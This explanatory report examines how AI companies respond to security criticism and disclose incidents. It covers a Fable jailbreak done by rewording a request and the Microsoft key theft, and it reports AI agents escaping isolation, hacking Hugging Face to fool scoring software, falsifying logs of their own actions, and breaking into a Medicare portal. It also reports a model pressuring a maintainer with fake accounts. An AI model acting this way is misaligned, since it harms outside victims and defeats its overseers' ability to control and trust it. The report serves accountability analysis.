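Anthropic disputed a claim in a better way in June 2026, when it gave Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, a White House report on a jailbreak of its Fable model. Moussouris said that Anthropic wasn't paying her. Willison (2026) reproduces her account from The Atlantic. The testers had given Fable deliberately insecure code. It refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when asked to "fix this code", and the testers then took some further steps by hand. Moussouris considered this "the model working as intended" for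 defenders.

A named, unpaid expert is more convincing than a company's press office. But Anthropic chose the expert, and people who haven't seen the report have to rely on her summary. Her facts can also be read as showing that the refusal offers little protection, because fixing insecure code requires finding its flaws, and an attacker can avoid the refusal by rewording the request. Whether that matters depends on what Anthropic meant the refusal to prevent.

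### Copyright and computer-crime law

Copyright law lets a company have its stolen or leaked material taken down quickly, often without going to court. Around the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code. Security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the release, and developers copied the code to GitHub. Anthropic responded with thousands of takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law on online copyright (Jenkins, 2026, *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*). GigaLaw's *Anthropic Sends Thousands of Takedown Notices for Claude Code* reports that more than 8,000 copies and adaptations were removed.

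Anthropic was targeting copies of its own code, not Shou for pointing out the leak, and that is a normal use of copyright. The scale still calls for caution, because thousands of adaptations may include a researcher's analysis that quotes only the lines it discusses. A company that sends takedown requests in bulk should look for such cases and exclude them.

Cisco sued its critic Michael Lynn under copyright law but couldn't keep his slides offline. Copyright covers the text of a presentation but not the fact that a router has a flaw, so such claims tend to draw attention to the flaw without fixing it. They also give other researchers a reason to publish before talking to the company, if they talk to it at all.

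Computer-crime law is appropriate against someone who downloads and keeps customers' mail, or who continues to break in after the company asks them to stop. A researcher who used her own test account and reported what she found has done neither. If the company offers a safe harbor, threatening her with this law would show other researchers that they can't rely on it.

### MeetingTV's suit against Koi Security

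MeetingTV, a US startup that hosts video meetings and webinars, says an inaccurate security report nearly put it out of business. On 30 December 2025, the security company Koi published a report about a hacking group that it called DarkSpectre and linked to China. Koi's list of internet addresses connected with the group's malware included one of MeetingTV's. Many security companies use such lists to decide what to block (Axios, *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings*, 2026), and their products began to block MeetingTV.

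MeetingTV asked Koi for a correction. On 12 February Koi removed the address and wrote that it had found "no evidence that this domain is connected or related in any way" to the hackers. On 18 March MeetingTV sued Koi and its founders in a federal court in Southern California, seeking damages and a retraction. In May it added Palo Alto Networks, which had bought Koi the month before.

MeetingTV alleges that Koi's AI system, Wings, invented the connection and that Koi published it without enough human checking. Its argument centres on a browser extension that Koi used to link two hacking campaigns. MeetingTV says it can't identify this extension among those listed in Koi's report and, according to TechRadar's *'The false attributions were the direct product of Koi’s unsupervised reliance'*, claims the extension did not exist. It also alleges that Koi never contacted it before publishing. SC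 Media's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI hallucinations* reports an alleged motive, that Koi wanted to show off its AI during talks about its sale.

No court has ruled that any of this is true. Axios found no direct evidence in MeetingTV's filings that AI had produced the error. Koi said in its correction that the address did appear in code it had analysed, so a human analyst could instead have read too much into that.

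In April Koi asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that security research is protected speech and that its report never accused MeetingTV of being the hackers. It added that other companies might have blocked MeetingTV for other reasons, such as old complaints about the service or a separate report by the security firm Proofpoint. MeetingTV's chief executive, Michael Robertson, says he resolved the Proofpoint dispute quickly. Palo Alto filed its own motion to dismiss around the end of June, the latest reported step in the case. According to CTech's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI error*, the company argues that researchers need protection when they make good-faith errors about matters of public interest.

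That concern is reasonable, because security firms would publish far less about attackers if every honest mistake could bankrupt them. But Koi's correction came 44 days after the report, and many companies that had copied the list did not copy the correction. Robertson says most of those he contacted either ignored him or said their customers would expect them to keep blocking. If Koi didn't contact MeetingTV before publishing, one email might have prevented the dispute. Researchers expect companies to answer their reports, and they should likewise contact a company before naming it.

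MeetingTV has a better case for using lawyers than most companies that threaten researchers. It objects to a specific statement that the publisher has withdrawn, it describes a continuing loss, and it asked for a correction before it sued. Even so, suing may not work. LabMD, a cancer-screening laboratory that has since closed, spent years suing the security company Tiversa over statements by Tiversa's chief executive about an exposed file of patients' data. A federal magistrate dismissed the last of those claims in May 2026 (Santoni, 2026, *Tiversa Escapes LabMD's Final Defamation Claims*). LabMD couldn't show "actual malice", which in US law means that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. Where that standard applies, a company can't win a defamation suit over an honest mistake, even one that did it serious damage.

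### Writing the reply

A company can settle most of this before anyone criticises it, by agreeing on a procedure like the following:

1. Check the claim before the claimant. An engineer tries the attack on the version the researcher named and on the current one. Until there is a result, the company says only that it is testing the claim and when it will next report.
2. Separate tone from substance. Somebody copies the factual claims out of the critic's post, leaving out the insults and the sales pitch, and marks each one as confirmed, wrong or not yet known. The reply deals with every item on that list.
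3. Let security staff approve the statement. The press office can make it clearer, but the person who reproduced the attack can strike out any sentence that isn't true, and nobody puts it back.
4. Use lawyers against a critic only for kinds of harm that the company has written down in advance. These could be keeping or publishing personal data, demanding money with a threat, continuing to break in after a request to stop, and refusing to correct a specific false statement that is causing losses. Embarrassment should not be on the list.

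Lawyers will still need to review some statements, because a company may have duties to regulators or investors, and a pending lawsuit can limit what it may say. If a company can't comment for legal reasons, it can say so.

Eurostar's reply to the press shows why the third step matters. It told City AM that "any issues identified during early testing were addressed promptly" and that it continued to strengthen its controls. This may be literally true of issues that Eurostar found itself, or of the time between finding Donald's email and fixing the flaws. But readers would take it to mean that Eurostar had responded promptly to Pen Test Partners, and anyone on the security team who had seen the June emails could have objected. Using the facts that were public in December, and adding some promises that Eurostar would have had to be willing to keep, it could have written:

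> On 11 June Pen Test Partners emailed us about four weaknesses in our website chatbot. We overlooked that email and a reminder a week later, and on 31 July we told the firm we had no record of its report. One of our security executives also suggested its messages could look like blackmail. They contained no threat, and we apologise. The chatbot has no access to customer accounts or to our other systems. Pen Test Partners did not test whether one visitor could open another visitor's chat, so we are checking this ourselves. By 9 January we will publish a list of the four weaknesses, with the date we fixed or expect to fix each one. Anyone who wrote to our old reporting address and heard nothing can use the new form, and we will reply within five working days.

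Pen Test Partners had already published the dates and the remark about blackmail, so Eurostar would have given away little by confirming them, though a cautious lawyer might still object to the admissions. Keeping the promises would have taken more work, since someone would have had to test the chats, finish the fixes and answer whatever else had been lost in the old mailbox.

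## Telling the public about the company's own security incidents

Readers had two accounts to compare when Pen Test Partners described the flaws in Eurostar's chatbot. But when a company's own AI agents break into someone else's systems, the company may hold most of the evidence, so the public depends on what it chooses to publish. AI companies had to write several accounts of such break-ins in 2026, and some were much better than others.

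### Six questions an incident report should answer

1. Whom did the incident harm, and when did the company tell them? Victims should hear before the public does, because they may need to change passwords or look for stolen data.
2. What happened, and on which dates? Readers can work out the delays if they know when the incident began, when the company discovered it and when it told the victims.
3. Why did it happen? The answer should cover missed warnings and managers' decisions as well as the technical fault.
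4. What has the company changed? Nobody can check "we have strengthened our monitoring", but an auditor can check a rule that staff must stop a test within 30 minutes of an alert.
5. What does the company still not know?
6. Who outside the company has checked the account, what could they see, and who paid them?

A company can't answer every question in its first notice about a security incident, and if it waits until it can, it will leave the victims exposed. It can instead publish what it knows, label any guess about the cause as a guess, and say when it will next report.

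### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but didn't know whose agent it was. Five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

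OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August with a longer technical report, explains how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, without the safeguards it applies to its public products. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet.

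OpenAI didn't notice at the time that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). An internal alert on 19 July started an investigation, which traced the attack to OpenAI's agents the next day. The company told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

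The August account is good on dates and causes. OpenAI admits that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this was, so they repaired the damage and the tests resumed. Westrum would expect this of an organisation in which bad news doesn't reach the people who could act on it. A company concerned only with its image would probably have left these details out.

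OpenAI's most reassuring claim is that its current monitoring system, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI also says that it used hindsight to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so their ability to catch this incident is weak evidence that they will catch the next one.

Forlini noticed that OpenAI had left out the instructions its researchers gave the agents. Without them, readers can't judge how far the agents departed from what they were told to do. She also found OpenAI's technical report less detailed than Hugging Face's, which contained code and evidence from the company's systems.

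### Was the first notice marketing?

Most of the criticism was about OpenAI's (2026) notice of 21 July, titled *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins wrote that if he had committed felony hacking, his press release "would have been written by lawyers, not my marketing team". Combs, in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, also quotes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who objected to describing the two companies as partners when Hugging Face had found an intruder that turned out to be OpenAI. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, said nobody would marvel at a chemical company's product if it had eaten through its container and spilled into the neighbourhood.

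The notice largely supports these criticisms. It includes a chart of what recent models can do, an invitation to apply for access to OpenAI's security models, and a friendly quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue. As first published, it gave no date for the attack. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but didn't mention that this was about a week after the break-in. OpenAI could have replaced the chart, the invitation and the quotation with three dates without removing anything readers needed.

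In OpenAI's defence, it published the notice a day after tracing the attack to its agents, named itself as the source, called its findings preliminary and admitted that it had reduced the models' safeguards. A notice written by lawyers might well have been less informative. Delangue also told reporters that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but he wasn't a neutral judge, because his company was getting access to OpenAI's security models.

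OpenAI updated the notice on 28 July to disclose that its models had also used accounts on four other services during the attack, and said it was notifying the owners. Fortune (2026) contrasted this seven-bullet-point update with the 23-page report Hugging Face published at about the same time.

### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, to investigate what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation with unusual openness. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had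 communicated and about 700 had joined the attack.

In July OpenAI said that the models were trying to get the answers to the test. METR later found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could fool it. The difference matters for prevention, because a company that believed OpenAI's explanation might have concentrated on hiding the answers.

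But METR's work covers only part of the incident. OpenAI set the dates the researchers could examine. The review excluded the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network, the company's investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, though the researchers say they note any removal that was important to their conclusions. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

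In a footnote, the researchers admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but investigators who need an invitation are in a weaker position than those appointed by law. Their report is good evidence about what the agents did, but it can't show whether OpenAI responded well. The Decoder reported in the summer that METR wanted AI companies to log such incidents systematically, and outsiders to investigate the most serious ones or at least review the findings.

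### The Medicare portal

OpenAI took far longer to tell the Australian government about a smaller break-in. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Documents later tabled in parliament show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew about it.

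OpenAI sent the email to an address where members of the public report security problems. It wrote that one of its models had "identified" a way to make the server carry out instructions. A researcher would report a flaw this way, but OpenAI's own agent had already used this one. OpenAI went on to admit that the model had read internal files and created a small test file, and said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. An official sorting through tip-offs could still have mistaken the email for a routine report. It would have been harder to misread if OpenAI had written, "Our AI agent broke into your portal on 19 June."

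The government was also slow, as staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then said that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach and complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). Hollingworth reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) that the incident might have affected three other government systems.

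OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past runs, which may explain why it took until August but doesn't explain the next 29 days. A company can warn a victim in two sentences and send the evidence later, and it can phone if nobody answers the email. OpenAI published its summary of the Hugging Face incident two weeks after its staff had recorded the Medicare breach, but the summary did not mention that breach.

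### Nineteen published cases

In early September outsiders revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over part of a German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The company said in a statement, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that it had usually treated misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, as a research question to discuss in publications. It said it had handled the Hugging Face case as a security incident because the harm there was a security breach. If so, the wiki case could have stayed private without a cover-up, because it had gone to people whose job was to write papers.

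OpenAI followed on 16 September with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six incident reports. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", as Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. It also introduced a process for staff to report safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

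By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases. Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose them. In one case, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency. OpenAI marked two of the four newest cases as critical.

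The published cases often include frank explanations of causes. In the hospital case, OpenAI admitted that its automated grading software had marked some of the model's answers correct, which could have reinforced that behaviour. The cases include less information about victims. For example, OpenAI didn't name the government website. It can be right to withhold a name while the owner is still repairing a flaw, but OpenAI could publish the date it told the owner without naming anyone.

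The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI decides what to leave out. Altman said in early October that OpenAI would disclose more incidents, but that none were as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). Outsiders cannot check whether the undisclosed incidents are less severe.

### Two reports on one failed test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident in July. It was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute said no harm had resulted. Anthropic's own report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*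 (2026), called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The institute set up the test and Anthropic made the model, so each could have blamed the other. Neither is a neutral investigator, but readers can compare the two reports, which they can't do when one company is the only source.

The institute also tested whether the model had attacked because it thought the maintainer was a fictional character. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, attacks were no less common. When asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the test.

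### Warnings that also sell the product

Critics also accuse AI companies of advertising their models by describing how dangerous they are. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly, and gave access to about 50 organisations. Bruce Schneier and David Lie responded in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, that the public had seen a "highlight reel" of successes and couldn't tell how typical they were.

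Critics complained mainly that Anthropic hadn't said how often the model raised false alarms. The company reported that security contractors who reviewed 198 of the model's findings agreed with its severity rating 89% of the time, but that doesn't show how many reports somebody had to discard first. A small team can use a model that produces 220 reports if 200 of them describe real flaws, but a company would need a large staff of experts to find the same 200 among 20,000 reports.

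Schneier and Lie thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly and called its decision to hold the model back "evidence of seriousness". A reader who commented on their essay dismissed the claim that the model was dangerous as "pure marketing hype" and compared it to OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2.

Anthropic has good reason to keep some details secret, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. But that reason doesn't apply to an overall false-alarm rate, which attackers couldn't use to find flaws. A company that cites users' safety as its reason for secrecy should withhold only information that could endanger them.

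A warning can also be both true and profitable, as Schneier had argued about researchers who publicise flaws. The security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's examples with smaller, cheaper, public models. This makes Mythos look less special, but it is further evidence that AI can find such flaws. Three months later, OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face, so the danger was real whether or not the warning helped sales.

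Fear of being accused of hype can also make companies less open. In July OpenAI published a candid report about a misbehaving internal model but kept it off its official account because it worried the report would look like self-promotion, according to the blogger thezvi. Companies could reduce the risk of seeming self-promotional by keeping sales material out of incident reports and including the unflattering numbers.

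### What regulators can demand

After the Hugging Face incident, but before most of these cases became public, two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar incidents. Ryan said the company refused to answer, as Fortune (2026) reported in September.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to hand over documents. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. The subpoenas reportedly sought documents about safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, so it could compare what a company told customers with what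 its staff wrote to each other. It has not announced any findings.

The European Commission has been asking both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month. Since August the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research, and that exemption might cover tests of unreleased models.

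Article 55 of that act requires companies with the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for some other kinds of serious harm. It isn't clear that these rules cover an internal model that breaks into an Australian website. If they do, OpenAI's 29 days would have been far too long. The Next Web pointed out that the wiki incident doesn't clearly fit the code's categories either. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the wiki incident but, as Fortune noted, would not say when.

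California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours. Three of the four categories of incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls. The deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe and must happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

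The Hugging Face incident might fit the fourth category, since METR found that agents had falsified small parts of the records of their own actions. But the agents were trying to fool scoring software during a hacking test, and a company's lawyers could dispute every condition of that category. The law also keeps these reports out of California's public records, so a company can comply without its customers learning anything, and customers therefore need a separate notice from the one sent to regulators.

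### Do more published incidents mean worse security?

The 19 cases OpenAI has published don't show that its agents behave worse than those of a company that has published none. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, so a company with no published cases probably either hasn't looked hard or hasn't published what it found. The same caution applies to the error counts in Edmondson's hospital study.

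Suppose one company's agents cause 40 incidents in a year, and the company detects 30 and publishes all 30. Another company's agents cause 200, and that company detects 20 and publishes five. Going by published incidents, the second company appears six times safer, although its agents caused five times as many.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all its evaluations and all its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, so its count could rise even if its agents behave better. The Hugging Face break-in still shows that OpenAI's containment and monitoring were inadequate in July, however well the company later described the incident.

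Delays in disclosure are harder to explain away than the number of incidents. A dash in the table means that no date was reported or that there was no outside victim to notify.

| Incident | Happened | OpenAI found out | Victim told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 21 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September |
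| Stranger's cryptocurrency | 26 June | September | — | October, by OpenAI |
| Grading model tried to file false reports | 6 October | — | — | By 16 October, by OpenAI |

The last case became public within ten days. This is encouraging, but the case was also among the easiest to disclose because OpenAI had no victim to notify. An improving company should find incidents sooner and tell victims within days.

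A company should also publish minor incidents and near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discusses near misses alongside mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. An agent that tries and fails to leave its test environment has harmed nobody, but the attempt can be a warning of a weakness. OpenAI had such a warning in late May, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

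Buyers can also check who revealed each incident first. A company can't easily manipulate this measure, because it doesn't control what outsiders find. Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Outsiders also exposed the wiki incident, which OpenAI's leaders had by then known about for weeks, according to Reuters.

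## Hearing employees' objections and giving security staff authority

Employees often know about a weakness before any outsider does, as an OpenAI team did six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Whether a warning helps depends on who may raise it, who has to answer it and who can stop the work. The best-documented study of a large AI vendor getting such decisions wrong is a US government panel's report on Microsoft, written after months of briefings from the company.

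### A stolen key at Microsoft

When someone logs in to an online mailbox, the provider issues a token, a piece of data that identifies them to the mail server. The provider signs each token with a secret key, and the server accepts any token with a valid signature. Someone who steals the key can make tokens for other people's mailboxes without knowing their passwords.

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government broke into email accounts using a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open company and government mailboxes too. The hackers got into the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

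On 15 June, the State Department noticed unusual access to its mail that Microsoft had missed. The next day, an alert the department had written itself also produced warnings, and it contacted Microsoft. The alert used a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. Microsoft took another ten days to realise that somebody was making tokens with its key.

The US government asked its Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, to investigate. The board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) calls the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate".

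### From decisions to a verdict on culture

The board's most telling evidence is that a seven-year-old key still worked because Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer keys. Microsoft had replaced them by hand, and infrequently, until the process caused a major outage in 2021. It had already automated the job for its business customers and meant to do the same for consumer accounts, but had not done so two years later. It also had no alert for old keys that were still active.

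Pausing key rotation must have seemed sensible just after an outage, because customers notice outages, while an old key does no visible harm until someone steals it. But a pause like this needs an end date and someone who has to justify extending it, and Microsoft seems to have had neither.

A Microsoft blog post also troubled the board. On 6 September 2023, the company wrote that the hackers had probably taken the key from a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. It soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key. Microsoft admitted this to the board in November but called the errors "not material". It corrected the post on 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Microsoft didn't know how the hackers had got the key, but until the correction, customers could reasonably believe that it did and that it had fixed the problem.

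The board gave five other reasons for its verdict:

- Microsoft relied on a customer to discover the theft.
- Other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, had rebuilt its login system after an attack in 2009 so that it could check whether it had really issued a token.
- Microsoft gave an engineer from a company it had bought access to its network on a laptop that hackers already controlled.
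- Russian hackers got into sensitive Microsoft email accounts in a separate attack, which the company disclosed in January 2024.
- So many people depend on Microsoft that it has to meet the highest standards.

The board conceded that any one of the failings "might be understandable", but thought that together they showed a company that gave security too low a priority. Its reasons aren't equally strong. A careful company can miss an infected laptop, and Microsoft's importance only shows how good its security should have been. The key and the blog post are much better evidence, because in both cases Microsoft knew about the problem, had an obvious remedy and didn't use it for months.

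The other cloud companies in the comparison had built their defences before this attack, which partly answers the objection that every mistake looks avoidable in hindsight. But the board learned about those defences largely from the companies themselves, and it wasn't investigating a break-in at any of them.

The board recommended that Microsoft's chief executive and directors deal with security culture themselves, publish a plan with dates and hold senior leaders responsible for it. It also suggested that Microsoft consider putting security ahead of new features until security had improved substantially. It recommended that all cloud companies stop charging extra for security logs, correct false statements promptly and issue CVEs even for flaws that customers don't have to fix themselves. The board quoted Bill Gates's 2002 memo on choosing security over features and concluded that Microsoft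 had drifted away from it, so any culture change the company was celebrating in 2012 had not lasted.

### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, while the board was still investigating, and expanded the programme in May 2024. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reported that the work so far was equivalent to 34,000 engineers working for 11 months. Cyber Security News' *Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative* reported that every employee now had a security goal tied to their performance review and that 99% had completed mandatory training.

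The company also decided that, from July 2024, security would determine a third of the individual-performance part of senior leaders' bonuses. This can help offset what an executive loses by delaying a launch for security reasons, but only if the people who set the bonus can tell good security from completed paperwork. For the financial year that ended in June 2024, before the rule took effect, chief executive Satya Nadella asked for a smaller cash bonus because of the security failures. He received about $5 million instead of nearly $11 million, a small cut compared with his total pay, which still rose to $79 million, mostly in shares.

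Microsoft called the initiative the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* accepts that the company seems sincere about doing better, but rejects this claim because Microsoft kept developing its main products, whereas it had halted that work after Gates's memo. Stopping new features would have been the most expensive way for Microsoft to show that its priorities had changed, and the board had suggested something close to that.

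Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as reached, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. Microsoft chose the objectives and graded the results itself. That is a modest result after more than two and a half years, although a company mainly worried about its image might have set easier objectives.

The outside evidence is mixed. In July 2025 attackers, including Chinese state groups, exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, that an earlier patch had failed to close. That month the researcher Dirk-jan Mollema reported that Microsoft's login system accepted tokens it should have rejected, which could have let an attacker become an administrator of almost any customer's accounts. The flaw was similar to the one from 2023, but Microsoft fixed it within days and later issued a CVE, even though customers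 had nothing to install. Microsoft seems to respond better than it did, but it's harder to tell whether it makes fewer dangerous mistakes. The review board's investigators never returned to check, because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed them in January 2025.

### The memo to OpenAI's board

No government panel has published a comparable review of an AI laboratory. Most public information about how laboratories treat internal warnings comes from former employees, and the best-known case is at OpenAI.

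Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology from staff discussions, though not from the systems where the company builds its models. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken nothing belonging to customers or partners and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The first is a fair reason not to alarm customers, but the second is weaker because the FBI might have been able to check whether the hacker had such ties. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, OpenAI said it had also informed its board and fixed the underlying problem.

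Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, said in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo calling the company's protection of its model weights and algorithmic secrets "egregiously insufficient" against foreign spies. By his account, colleagues and a few leaders mostly told him it was helpful. After a major security incident some weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members, who then apparently pressed the company's leaders about security. He says that the leaders were very unhappy, that human resources gave him an official warning, and that someone there told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

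OpenAI fired him in spring 2024 and told staff that he had leaked information. By his account, the leak was a document of safety ideas that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. The company also accused him of not being forthcoming during its investigation. He says the company told him it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because it had already warned him over the memo.

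OpenAI denies this. Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson, said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised but that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims.

Nobody has published documents that would settle the matter. Aschenbrenner had an obvious interest in his version, though he also turned down nearly $1 million in shares rather than sign the agreement that came with them. Patel suggested, in OpenAI's defence, that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the normal chain of command. That would be a reasonable complaint about most disagreements at work, but directors are supposed to supervise the executives, and they can't do so if security concerns reach them only through the executives.

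Bourgeois's statement addresses the dismissal but not the earlier warning. If OpenAI did warn the employee for writing to directors, colleagues who heard about it had a reason to keep quiet, regardless of why the company later fired him. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that OpenAI did not respond to its questions.

### Who may speak, and to whom

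Former employees often couldn't tell such stories. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would drop these terms and not enforce them in existing agreements. Anthropic later admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them either.

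In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to give up non-disparagement agreements about risks, provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, tolerate open criticism, and not punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They accepted that companies needed to protect trade secrets. This is the main difficulty with the proposals, because a worried engineer may not be able to describe a weakness without revealing how the system works.

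Some AI companies now have formal policies for hearing employees' concerns. OpenAI published its rules for raising concerns in 2024, which include an anonymous hotline, and added an internal process for reporting safety issues in September 2026. Anthropic set up a way for staff to anonymously report breaches of its safety policy.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for these reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell directors about the reports at least once a quarter.

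The Californian law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when the danger involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An engineer who finds that the email assistant leaks customers' mail would have to rely on more general employment law. The law might have protected Aschenbrenner for his memo about the theft of model weights, if he could have shown that a theft threatened a catastrophe on that scale and that the directors counted as people with authority over him. It would not have protected him for sending a document to outside researchers.

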